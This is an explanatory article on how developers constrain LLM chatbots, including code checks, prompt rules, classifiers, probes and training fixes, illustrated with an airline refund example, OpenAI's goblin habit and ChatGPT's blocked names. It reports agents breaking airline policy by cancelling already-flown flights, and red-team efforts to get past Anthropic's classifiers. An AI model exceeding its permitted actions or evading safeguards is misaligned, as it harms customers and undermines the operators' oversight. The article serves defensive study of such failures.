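# Per-case guardrails in large language models, and why a model's behaviour is hard to control from the inside

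## What a per-case rule is, and how a learned model differs from written software

A large language model is a computer system that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies use such models to run chatbots that answer customers, write code or look up records. When a chatbot gives an answer its developer does not want, the developer often tries to correct that one kind of answer without changing anything else. Such a correction is a per-case rule. It can be an instruction, a filter or a training target, and it changes the chatbot's behaviour in one named kind of situation. "Guardrail" is a more common term, but a somewhat narrower one. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) uses it for an algorithm that takes a model's inputs or outputs and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce a risk. A sentence in the model's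 instructions or a round of extra training can serve the same purpose without being a guardrail in that sense.

Suppose an airline has a chatbot on its website that answers questions and can call functions in the booking system, including one that looks up a ticket and one that pays a refund. The airline does not refund a ticket once the passenger has flown any part of it. The chatbot tells a customer who has just flown back from Lisbon that her refund is on its way. The airline now wants a rule that the chatbot must not promise a refund after travel.

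Something similar happened to Air Canada. According to *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots* (Stanley and Lettie, 2024), a report from the American research organisation MITRE, the airline had to refund a passenger in February 2024 after its chatbot gave wrong information about its policy. Air Canada argued that the correct information appeared elsewhere on its website. The tribunal replied that a customer cannot be expected to know which parts of a website are more accurate than others. The report lists the case under false information and has a separate category for outputs that make a deal or commitment the company did not intend. The invented airline has to worry about both. It also has to worry about both a message that promises money and a transaction that pays it, which the four forms of the rule treat very differently.

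### Tokens, weights and training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words turned into numbers. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The weights are the billions of learned numbers that determine the result, so each step computes

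P(next token | all the text so far; weights).

"All the text so far" starts with the system prompt, a text the developer writes to describe how the chatbot should behave. The customer's message comes after it.

Training sets the model's weights. First, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts them so that the model assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next in a very large body of text. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. Developers may supply example answers for it to imitate. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal scores the model's answers and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The weights normally stay fixed once the chatbot goes into service. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute caution in *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?* that this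 separation between training and running is a feature of current systems, which a future algorithm might change.

Whether all this counts as software depends partly on how the word is defined. A commenter in the online discussion *ai is not software* compares the weights to a photograph and the program that runs them to a photo editor. The weights are data that training software calculated, but using them still requires ordinary software. The comparison is useful to someone who wants to add a rule because it shows that the rule could go in either the written program around the model or the weights.

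### One rule in four forms

As code, the airline's rule can be one line inside the refund function:

`if any(leg.flown for leg in booking.legs): refuse_refund()`

Before any payment, the computer reads the booking record. If the record shows even one leg as flown, the function stops, regardless of how the customer phrased the request or what the model wrote. This check can still fail to prevent a wrong payment if the record is wrong, or if another function pays out money without the same check. It also has no effect on what the model writes in the chat.

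As part of the system prompt, the rule might read:

> Do not promise, offer or imply a refund if the customer has already flown any part of the ticket.

This sentence becomes a couple of dozen tokens ahead of the customer's message, and no component executes it. Those tokens affect the probabilities of later ones, making openings like "Unfortunately" more likely and "Your refund" less likely. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 20% of replies to late refund requests contained a promise before the change and 0.5% do after it. Over 10,000 such requests, the promises fall from 2,000 to 50, which is a large improvement but still leaves 50 customers with a written promise.

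A classifier is a separate learned model that scores a text as allowed or disallowed. The airline could give it this policy:

> A reply violates the rule if it states or implies that the airline will refund a partly or wholly used ticket. Explaining the refund rule or offering a refund for an unused ticket is not a violation.

*Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes a system that produces such classifiers by compiling an organisation's written policy into prompts for a small language model, which then judges inputs and outputs in real time. Llama Guard, which Meta trained specifically for this work, also takes in both sides of a conversation and predicts which of the developer's categories they fall into. Dong and colleagues point out that its reliability isn't guaranteed, because the result depends on how well the model captures the categories and how accurately it predicts. In the airline's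 case, the classifier might give "You should see the money within a week" a score of 0.83, and the airline might block everything above 0.8. A lower threshold would catch more promises but also wrongly block more acceptable replies, which are called false positives.

The fourth form is a set of training examples. The developers write a few hundred conversations in which customers ask for a refund after flying. Some customers are polite, some are angry, and some are confused about which ticket they mean. Each conversation comes with a good reply that explains the rule, and perhaps a bad reply that promises a refund, so that training can make the good reply more likely relative to the bad one. Training changes the weights, but nobody can locate the refund rule in them. The same weights also produce replies about baggage, seat changes and flights the airline cancelled. Customers whose flights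 were cancelled by the airline are owed a refund, so the examples also need to include requests that should be granted.

In the formula above, the prompt sentence changes the text the prediction depends on, and training changes the weights. The line of code and the classifier leave the prediction unchanged and act on the model's output.

### The path of one message

A customer writes to the airline's chatbot, "I flew out on Monday but I'm not using the return. Can I have my money back?" Stanley and Lettie divide the handling of such a message into six phases. Their scheme concerns what a chatbot tells people, so the table adds a step for the function call this chatbot can make.

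| Step | What happens | Where a per-case rule can act |
|---|---|---|
| Input processing | Software receives and checks the message | Filter or classifier on the input |
| Intent matching | Software compares the message with known kinds of question | Code that sends a preapproved refund answer |
| Content generation | The model computes a reply, or a request to call a function | System-prompt sentence; earlier training, through the weights |
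| Function call | The booking system receives the request | Line of code in the refund function |
| Automated review | Software checks the draft reply | Filter or classifier on the output |
| Human review | In some services, an employee reads the draft | The employee's own instructions |
| Presentation | The website displays the reply | Fixed notice or link to the refund terms |

Few chatbots use every step, and generation and function calls may alternate several times before the customer sees anything. If the airline's refund function has no check of its own, a classifier at the review step can approve a polite reply after the airline has paid the refund. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) makes this distinction between content safety and execution safety, and classes Llama Guard as content safety because it does not address whether a function call is authorised.

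### Which guardrails are if-statements

Some guardrails are literally "just if-statements" that programmers added by hand, though a common complaint describes all guardrails this way. The check in the refund function is a conditional, and so is a filter (ordinary code that matches a pattern) that blocks any reply containing "we will refund". The classifier's last step is also a conditional, which blocks if the score exceeds 0.8, but a learned model produces the score. The system-prompt sentence contains the word "if", but no branch in any program corresponds to it or to the training examples.

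Commercial tools mix written rules and learned models. Developers who use Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails write dialogue rules in a scripting language, much like ordinary programming. But the tool finds which rule applies by converting the user's message into a vector, a list of numbers, and looking for the stored examples with the closest vectors, as Dong and colleagues explain. Guardrails AI, another open-source tool, is closer to what the complaint describes. It checks a reply against a written specification of its format and, if the check fails, asks the model for a corrected version and checks again. Developers can add a learned classifier when checking the format isn't enough.

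Even a real if-then rule is exact only about the condition it tests, which may not be the one the airline cares about. The filter for "we will refund" blocks the harmless reply "We will refund only unused tickets" but misses "The money will be back on your card by Friday", which promises a refund.

In the preprint *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) examine how general this problem is. They call a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. Either condition is easy to meet alone. For example, a guard that blocks everything never lets a forbidden output through. They prove that, for a model that can produce any finite string of text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether a given string violates it. If such an algorithm exists, it can serve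 as the guard. Conversely, an exact guard gives a way to check any string against the policy, which is to search for a prompt and random seed that make the model produce the string, then see whether the guard blocks it. A policy that bans a list of phrasings is decidable. Idealised policies about whether a text is true, or about what a program will do when it runs, are not, and every guard for them misjudges infinitely many strings.

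The airline's classifier may still work well, because the theorem counts misjudged strings and puts no lower bound on the average error. A guard could misjudge infinitely many texts and still do well on the ones customers actually see. Real replies also have a maximum length, and Amer and colleagues list bounded outputs among the cases where exact enforcement remains possible. The airline's first problem is that its policy doesn't specify which sentences count as promises. For example, "You should be fine" might be a promise if the customer has just asked whether the money will come. Until somebody specifies which sentences count, there is no definite set of forbidden outputs for a guard to enforce. Payments are easier to control, because the same preprint shows that a monitor that sees every action and can stop each one in time can exactly enforce a ban on a named set of actions.

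### Grown models and built systems

When written software issues a wrong refund, the cause is a wrong or missing line of code. The programmer finds it, changes it, and can usually work out what else depends on it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that this does not carry over to language models. He writes that an ordinary program does something because a human specifically programmed it to. Generative AI systems, he says, quoting his co-founder Chris Olah, are "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the architecture, the data and the training algorithm, but nobody designs the mechanisms that emerge inside the model.

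Yudkowsky and Soares make the same claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), whose second chapter is titled "Grown, Not Crafted". In the book's online *Resources for Chapter 2*, they grant that AIs are code running on computers but deny that they resemble handcrafted software. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, they compare AIs with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. They write that Deep Blue's engineers could have explained exactly what every number in it meant and predicted with some confidence what changing one would do.

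They also describe a small repair to a language model that kept answering that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at the laboratory Transluce found strong activity inside the model associated with dates and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When they suppressed that activity, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration and remarked that the same fix would have been trivial in a five-line Python program.

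Amodei would bet on reliable tools for diagnosing models within five to ten years, while the book expresses doubt that research on model internals can catch up at its present pace. But they agree about the present situation, which is what matters to the airline. The weights contain no refund line that a developer could amend, but the developer can change the prompt or the training and then look at the output.

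However, the thesis is about the model, and the airline deploys much more than a model. *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*, the roadmap of the AI company Conjecture, accepts that AIs are more grown than written but still proposes to treat AI as a software problem. A growing body of engineering work takes the same approach. *ADMITBench* (2026) surveys some of this work and identifies a common principle, which is to keep the component that generates text separate from the component trusted to make the decision.

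The most direct evidence for this view comes from a simulated airline. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark of 50 customer-service tasks. Under its policy, the agent cannot help once the customer has flown any portion of the flight. In the original benchmark this rule was only in the prompt, and the agent could cancel a flight that had already taken place. The researchers kept the full policy in the system prompt and ran the tasks under two conditions. In one, code checks around the booking functions blocked violations, and in the other, the checks only recorded them. In the record-only runs, 52% of runs on GPT-4o and 20% on GPT-5 broke at least one rule that code could have enforced, and another 10% of the GPT-5 runs could not be classified.

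With the checks switched on there were no such violations, because the code rules them out by construction. The experiment also tested whether the checks made ordinary service worse, and found no sign that they did. The share of tasks that the agent completed at the first attempt rose from 36% to 48% with GPT-4o and from 68% to 70% with GPT-5, though neither gain was statistically significant. Both models are more than a year old, and newer ones may well break fewer rules when the rules are only in the prompt, but the guarantee from the code does not depend on which model is used.

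Across three benchmarks, Hong and colleagues judged that code could enforce 93 of 126 requirements, nearly all of them with simple checks. The share may be different elsewhere, because those benchmarks cover agents with narrow jobs and a short list of functions, and a language model wrote one of the three policies. The remaining requirements were mostly about what the agent says, including its tone, the order of its questions, and the rule that it should give only information that came from the user or its tools. A rule against promising refunds in the chat belongs in this group, because code that blocks the payment does not stop the agent from promising it.

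Engineers can narrow that gap by rewriting the requirement. For a rule against offering compensation unprompted, the same researchers suggest a cruder but enforceable version that blocks the compensation functions until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". The airline could restrict the chatbot's text in a similar way, by answering every refund question with a fixed paragraph from its lawyers. Some component must still recognise that "I'm not using the return, what happens now?" is a refund question, and if customers can write freely, that is again a statistical judgement. A button marked "Refunds" would remove the need for that judgement, but customers would then be using a menu instead of the chatbot the airline wanted.

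## Finding the cause of an unwanted behaviour before fixing it

The airline wants its chatbot to stop promising refunds, but it doesn't yet know why the chatbot makes these promises. The cause could be an out-of-date policy in the system prompt, training examples copied from human agents who sometimes made exceptions, or a reward signal that gave high scores to whatever customers liked to hear. A correction for one of these causes may do nothing about the others.

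In a learned model, an unwanted behaviour does not trace back to a faulty line of code. A developer can record every calculation behind an answer, but the record does little to reveal the cause, because an enormous number of training examples shaped the weights together. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), which proposes a method for tracing answers to training data, explains that a single example's effect is spread so thinly across the model's parameters that it is hard to distinguish from noise.

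Developers therefore rely heavily on comparison. They change one thing, keep the rest as similar as they can, and see whether the behaviour changes.

| What the developer compares | Example from the airline | Where a difference points |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions | The same refund questions put to the old model and the new one | Something that changed between the two |
| User settings | Customers who chose a "friendly" tone and customers who did not | The setting, or the kind of customer who chooses it |
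| Prompts | The same questions with and without one paragraph of the prompt | That paragraph |
| Reward scores | Scores for answers that promise a refund and for answers to the same question that do not | A reward that favours promises |
| Training data | A model trained with certain examples and one trained without them | Those examples |

Comparing two versions of a model takes some care. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of models' stock phrases, recommends recording the exact model, date, prompt and settings, because a company can replace a model without changing its name. Xiaomi did so on 25 September 2026, when it replaced MiMo-V2.6-Pro with a less repetitive version under the same name. The review also separates the share of answers that contain a phrase from the share in which the phrase is out of place. The first share may rise only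 because the model's answers have become longer, which gives any phrase more chances to appear.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a search in unusual detail, though for a much less serious fault than a refund promise. The company's models had started putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collected examples from users, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins". There was no collapse in a test score to alert the developers, and a single goblin in an answer did no harm.

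In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking its verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the release and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which the company did not find especially alarming at the time. OpenAI does not publish the starting rates or mention adjusting for the length of the answers. The comparison roughly dates the change, though OpenAI adds that the habit may have started earlier. It does not identify the cause, because a new version usually differs from the last in many ways at once.

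The creatures became more common still with GPT-5.4, and this time the company compared user settings. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of these, called Nerdy, came with a system prompt that told the model to be a playful mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses therefore contained the remaining 33.3% of mentions. Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses gives the concentration:

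(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) = 26.68 ÷ 0.342 ≈ 78

On average, responses under the Nerdy personality mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. The total number of mentions cancels out of this ratio, so it measures how concentrated the habit was in Nerdy, not how common it was overall. A third of the mentions occurred outside Nerdy, so retiring the personality would not be enough to stop them.

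A ratio of 78 doesn't by itself show that training was the cause, because the Nerdy prompt already encourages whimsy, and people who choose a nerdy personality may ask more questions about fantasy games. OpenAI thought the prompt explained part of the quirkiness. But mentions of goblins seemed to increase from one release to the next, so the company suspected that something in its personality training was amplifying them.

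OpenAI therefore looked at the reward signals from reinforcement learning. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. A reward unaffected by those words would have done so in roughly half.

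Training can make a model mention goblins more often even if nobody asked for them. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question about a dirty oven, and two of them call the oven a goblin. If those two score slightly higher than the other six, the algorithm makes answers like them slightly more likely. On a later question, perhaps three of the eight answers will mention a goblin, and the same scoring preference will then favour all three.

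This comparison is better controlled than the one between user settings because both groups of answers responded to the same tasks, but it still doesn't isolate the effect of the word "goblin". Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward may have been scoring that playfulness. A developer could check by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the answer again, but OpenAI reports no such test and doesn't say how large the difference in scores was. The distinction may not matter much for fixing the model, since the reward would encourage goblins in either case.

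### How the habit reached other answers

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To find out why goblins also appeared without it, the company tracked how often the model mentioned them during training, with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. As a hypothetical example, if goblin mentions rose from 100 to 300 per 10,000 answers with the prompt, they might have risen from 1 to 3 without it. The second increase is tiny in absolute terms, but nearly all of ChatGPT's answers are given without the Nerdy prompt.

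OpenAI measured the differences described so far, but it infers from the parallel rise that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's other answers. It writes that the evidence "suggests" this. Transfer is plausible, because the same weights produce the answers in both conditions. But a third factor, such as goblins in some other part of the training data, could have raised both rates. To rule that out, OpenAI would have needed to train the model again, changing only the Nerdy reward, and its account does not mention such a run.

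The company also describes a feedback loop through which later training could have spread the habit further. The loop starts when the reward favours a playful style and some of the highly scored answers happen to mention goblins. The model then mentions goblins more often in the answers it writes during training. Developers often reuse a model's own answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which that model or its successor learns by imitation. Imitating the answers that mention goblins makes goblins more likely again, even if the reward is no longer present.

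A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Counting animal words could not have separated the tics from the legitimate uses, which is why Wu and colleagues want someone to judge each phrase in context. The search confirms that the fine-tuning data contained the material for the loop. How much of the increase came through the loop and how much through direct transfer is unknown, because OpenAI gives no figure for either.

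A stronger test is to change the suspect training data and retrain the model. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) did this in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* with OLMo 2, a language model that sometimes complied with dangerous requests it should have refused. They compared the model's internal activity on such requests with its activity on the pairs of better and worse answers used in its training, and ranked the pairs by similarity. Retraining without the highest-ranked pairs reduced the behaviour by 63%, or by 78% when they kept those pairs but swapped which answer counted as better. These results are evidence that the pairs helped cause the behaviour, but a good part of it remained, so it also had sources that the changes did not reach.

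A study from outside the company offers a partial check on the goblin case. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on answers that all mentioned a goblin, each time under one fixed system prompt, and then tested them under other prompts. A Llama model trained under "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in 60% of answers under that prompt and in 51% under the others. But when the training prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, with a gap of about 62 percentage points between it and the rest.

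How far the habit spread depended heavily on the model's earlier training, so this result is weaker evidence against OpenAI's explanation than it first appears. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a model to mention goblins in two rounds, first with no system prompt and then under one of three specific prompts. With only the second round, goblins appeared in 0.4% of answers under other prompts. With only the first, they appeared in 46%, and with both, in 68%. The second round therefore added about 22 points under other prompts once the model had already learned the habit without a system prompt.

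OpenAI trains its models in several stages, and reused answers could supply that general setting if they enter the fine-tuning data without the Nerdy prompt. The experiment therefore fits the feedback loop somewhat better than it fits direct transfer from a habit learned only under Nerdy. The fit is loose in either case, because the experiment's models were far smaller than ChatGPT's and learned to mention goblins by imitation, whereas OpenAI's account begins with a reward.

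All the other evidence comes from the company that made the mistake. Outsiders cannot inspect the usage logs, the reward scores or the training data, and OpenAI published percentages without the counts behind them. The account blames the company's own reward, which makes it easier to believe. Companies also have more reason to write up a successful search than a failed one, which would make diagnosis look more reliable than it is. But in September 2026 OpenAI said it would publish reports of misaligned behaviour whether or not it had fully explained the behaviour, according to *‘Be Transparent Only If Asked’* (Pearl, 2026).

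### Suppressing the symptom or removing the cause

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. The company also removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered examples containing creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so these changes came too late for it. Mentions of goblins and gremlins rose again in GPT-5.5, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. The behaviour was now in the model's weights, so OpenAI could not remove it by switching off a setting.

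Employees who tested GPT-5.5 in Codex immediately noticed its talk of goblins. OpenAI added a hot fix, a short system-prompt instruction meant to suppress the fault until a later model no longer has it. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, quoted the instruction on 28 April. It forbids talk of "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and any other animal or creature, unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to what the user asked. Ars Technica's *OpenAI Codex system prompt includes explicit directive to "never talk about goblins"* (2026) reported that the sentence appears twice in instructions more than 3,500 words long. Some people suspected a publicity stunt. According to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, Nick Pash, who works on Codex, denied this and partly confirmed that the model's habit was the reason. OpenAI published its full explanation on 29 April,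 the day after the first press report.

The named creatures match the tic words from the fine-tuning data, so the diagnosis may well have helped with the wording. The rest of the sentence goes much further than the diagnosis by banning all other animals, including frogs, even though OpenAI had found most mentions of frogs legitimate. The ban is also too narrow to cover the original complaint that the model was overfamiliar, because a model can be overfamiliar without mentioning animals. Wu and colleagues make the general point that lists of banned words can change a model's vocabulary without changing its judgements.

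An instruction in Codex also doesn't help a product that runs the same model with a different prompt. Gizmodo describes chat logs, posted by a Google employee, in which an agent built on GPT-5.5 with the separate program OpenClaw used "goblin" several times in one day. Even within Codex, the ban is only text, and OpenAI published a command that users could run to remove it.

A developer who has diagnosed an unwanted behaviour can suppress the symptom now, remove the cause from the next model, or do both, as OpenAI did. Suppression is quick and easy to undo, and it makes sense even while the cause is uncertain. Removing the cause can fix the behaviour in every product that uses the next model, but it takes a training cycle, and the developer may not discover a wrong diagnosis until the cycle ends. OpenAI's account includes no results from a model trained after the repair. Because the company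 changed the reward and the data together, a successor without the goblin problem would show that the combination worked, but not which change was necessary.

The choice is simpler when the cause is in the prompt, because deleting the faulty lines removes it without any training. xAI attributed the antisemitic posts its chatbot Grok produced in July 2025 to a cause of this kind, as Willison recorded. If the airline rents its model from another company, it can quickly correct an outdated refund policy in its own prompt, but it cannot change a training reward that led the model to please customers. It can report that fault to the supplier, but it will need its own rule to stop the promises until a better model arrives.

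## Checking inputs, outputs and actions outside the model

An airline that rents its model can still put a rule in the ordinary software around it. The rule will work more reliably if the software has to recognise a flown ticket, which is easy for code, than if it has to recognise a promise.

### Code that authorises an action

The model requests a payment by writing a call such as `refund(booking="K7TQ2M", amount=240)`. The one-line check in the refund function can guarantee that no money goes out for a used ticket only if it reads the flight status from the booking record. If the model instead filled in an argument called `ticket_unused`, the check would test only what the model wrote, and a model that wrongly promises refunds may also wrongly write `true`. For the same reason, the customer's identity should come from the login, not the chat. If the booking record is unavailable, the function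 should refuse to pay.

When the code rejects a refund, it can send the reason back to the model, which makes a correct reply more likely. But the model may still write "I've submitted your refund" straight afterwards. It would be risky for the airline to rely on displaying an official confirmation after each real payment and announcing that nothing else counts as one, because Air Canada's similar defence failed. To stop the model from making false promises, the airline has to check the text of its replies.

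### Filters that match exact text

A filter that checks everything a website displays can guarantee only that the exact strings on its list never appear. OpenAI appears to have used such a list to keep ChatGPT from saying certain people's names.

In April 2023 Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Australia, threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation. Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT had named him among those found guilty in a bribery case at Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank. Hood had worked there, but according to his lawyers he reported the bribes, and he never faced charges. He told The Courier, a regional newspaper, that ChatGPT mixed paragraphs of correct names and dates with the claim that he had spent 30 months in jail.

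Accounts of how the dispute ended differ. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements within the 28 days Hood had given it, and that the first filter on a name may date from then. Hood mentioned no agreement to The Courier. He said OpenAI ignored his lawyers, then pointed to a disclaimer on its website, and eventually changed the product. After that, the newer version of ChatGPT described his role correctly, and the older one returned an error message when users asked about him. He dropped the case mainly because of its cost, though the changes had also reduced the damages he could expect.

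The block attracted little attention until late November 2024, when users noticed that ChatGPT could not output the name "David Mayer". It would start an answer, delete it, and display "I'm unable to produce a response". 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same error for two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. Other users reported it for the television presenter David Faber, the Italian data-protection lawyer Guido Scorza, and Hood.

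OpenAI said very little about this. According to the Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024), the company first said that ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy. It then said of David Mayer that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name". OpenAI lifted that block, but Cuthbertson's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* (2024) reports that the other five names still produced errors on 3 December. The company would not comment on individual cases.

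Everything else about the mechanism is inference, though some of it is well supported. Ars Technica found that the names caused no errors in OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. If the cause were in the model's weights, the errors would probably have appeared there too. A special system prompt could explain why ChatGPT and the API differed, but it could not delete text already on the screen. Both facts suggest a check on ChatGPT's output, which reporters described as a hard-coded rule, though OpenAI never confirmed that description.

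The reasons for choosing these names are much less certain. Turley had complained publicly in 2023 that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment accusation against him, which makes his case resemble Hood's. Scorza had written about getting OpenAI to delete his data under European privacy law. Nobody had a convincing explanation for Faber, and Zittrain said he had not asked for a block. Mark Walters's name caused no error, even though Walters, a radio host, had sued OpenAI for defamation. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* accused Ars Technica of presenting speculation as knowledge. The Ars reporter replied in the comments that OpenAI knew of his reporting and had not disputed it. This is weak support, because OpenAI was confirming and disputing almost nothing.

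Several reporters also asked ChatGPT what had happened. It replied to The New York Times that it wasn't sure (*Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name*, 2024). Its answers aren't evidence either way, because a model has no access to a filter that runs after it and can only produce a plausible explanation.

The block affected everyone who shared a name on the list. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not use ChatGPT to sort the class list. Another David Mayer, a theatre historian in Manchester, had payments frozen and travel cancelled in his last years because a Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had used his name. He died in 2023, and The New York Times could not establish whether his case was connected to the block. The block also had drawbacks for the people it may have been meant to protect. ChatGPT could no longer say that Hood had been convicted, but where the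 filter applied, it also could not say that he was the whistleblower. Turley, whom OpenAI never contacted, objected to being "falsely named in such accounts and then effectively erased by the program".

### How a classifier applies a written policy

OpenAI presumably wanted to stop false statements about Hood, and the airline wants to stop false promises. Such statements and promises have no fixed wording, so both companies need a classifier. The developer begins with a written policy. Dong and colleagues observe that establishing the requirements is often the difficult part of building a guardrail. The developer can then turn the policy into verdicts in more than one way.

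Developers traditionally have people label thousands of texts as allowed or disallowed, then train a classifier on the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier is never given the policy itself. Training fits it to whatever the disallowed examples have in common. If the airline starts refunding airport taxes on used tickets, it needs new labels and has to retrain the classifier.

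OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models from October 2025, takes the policy as input along with each text it checks, writes out a chain of reasoning, and gives a verdict. The airline could add a sentence about airport taxes and use the revised policy on the next message. Its staff could also read the reasoning behind a wrong verdict, although OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) cautions that this reasoning can include invented content that does not reflect the policy.

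Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers combine elements of both. The company writes a "constitution" of rules, uses it to generate artificial examples of allowed and disallowed text, and trains a classifier on them. The rules described in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* permit college chemistry homework, for example, and forbid the synthesis of certain restricted chemicals. Changing the policy still requires retraining the classifier, but not collecting and labelling thousands of real messages first.

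The classifier also needs enough of the conversation to interpret a reply. "Yes, that's right" is a refund promise if the customer has just asked, "So I'll get my money back?" Anthropic's first system checked the input and the output separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two checks with an "exchange classifier" that reads the output together with the input.

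Chatbots display their replies as they produce them, so this classifier must also score a reply before it is complete. This complicates training because the training label covers the whole exchange. "Your refund", for example, might continue with "will arrive on Friday" or with "request was unsuccessful". If every position in the text counted equally, training would push the score for this harmless opening towards the middle, because it appears in both good and bad replies. For one of their classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues therefore give most weight to the positions where the score is highest. They also average the scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a high score on a single token does not cut off an acceptable reply.

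### Measured accuracy and cost

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard by giving it several policies at once and counting a text as correct only if the model judged it correctly under all of them. The larger version was correct on 46.3% of texts, compared with 43.2% for the much bigger GPT-5 in its reasoning mode and 52.2% for an internal OpenAI tool. Average accuracy on a single policy is higher than these figures. For example, a classifier that was right 92.6% of the time on each of ten independent policies would be right on all ten for only about 46% of texts (0.926¹⁰ ≈ 0.46). OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so outsiders can't calculate the accuracy on a single one.

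On two older public test sets, the larger model reached F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3%. The F1 score combines the share of flagged texts that are prohibited with the share of prohibited texts that the classifier flags. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better. Reasoning about every message also takes a lot of time and computing. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which messages get the slower check, but in some launches safety reasoning still took up as much as 16% of its total computing.

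Anthropic has published more detailed figures for its classifiers, which have the narrower task of detecting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic reports that the first generation reduced the success rate of attempts to get past the safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to computing costs and wrongly refused 0.38% more harmless requests. To test the later systems, Cunningham and colleagues had people try to obtain answers to eight dangerous questions. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when one method produced answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

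| System | Added computing (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Share of real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

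The most recent system starts with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes for each token. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. If the score is high, a larger external classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two results with weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

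In the system with two external classifiers, the small one uses about a third as much compute as the large one and passes on about 10% of traffic. Together they use about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, for a total of about 0.055. That is roughly an eighth of 0.43, which matches the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. Anthropic puts the final system's extra compute at about 1%.

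The evidence for improved accuracy is less clear. The lower three rows of the table list two, five and one discovered vulnerabilities, too few to rank those systems with confidence. Determined users find wordings that a check misses, and according to the same paper, experts outside the main test programme eventually defeated the system in the third row.

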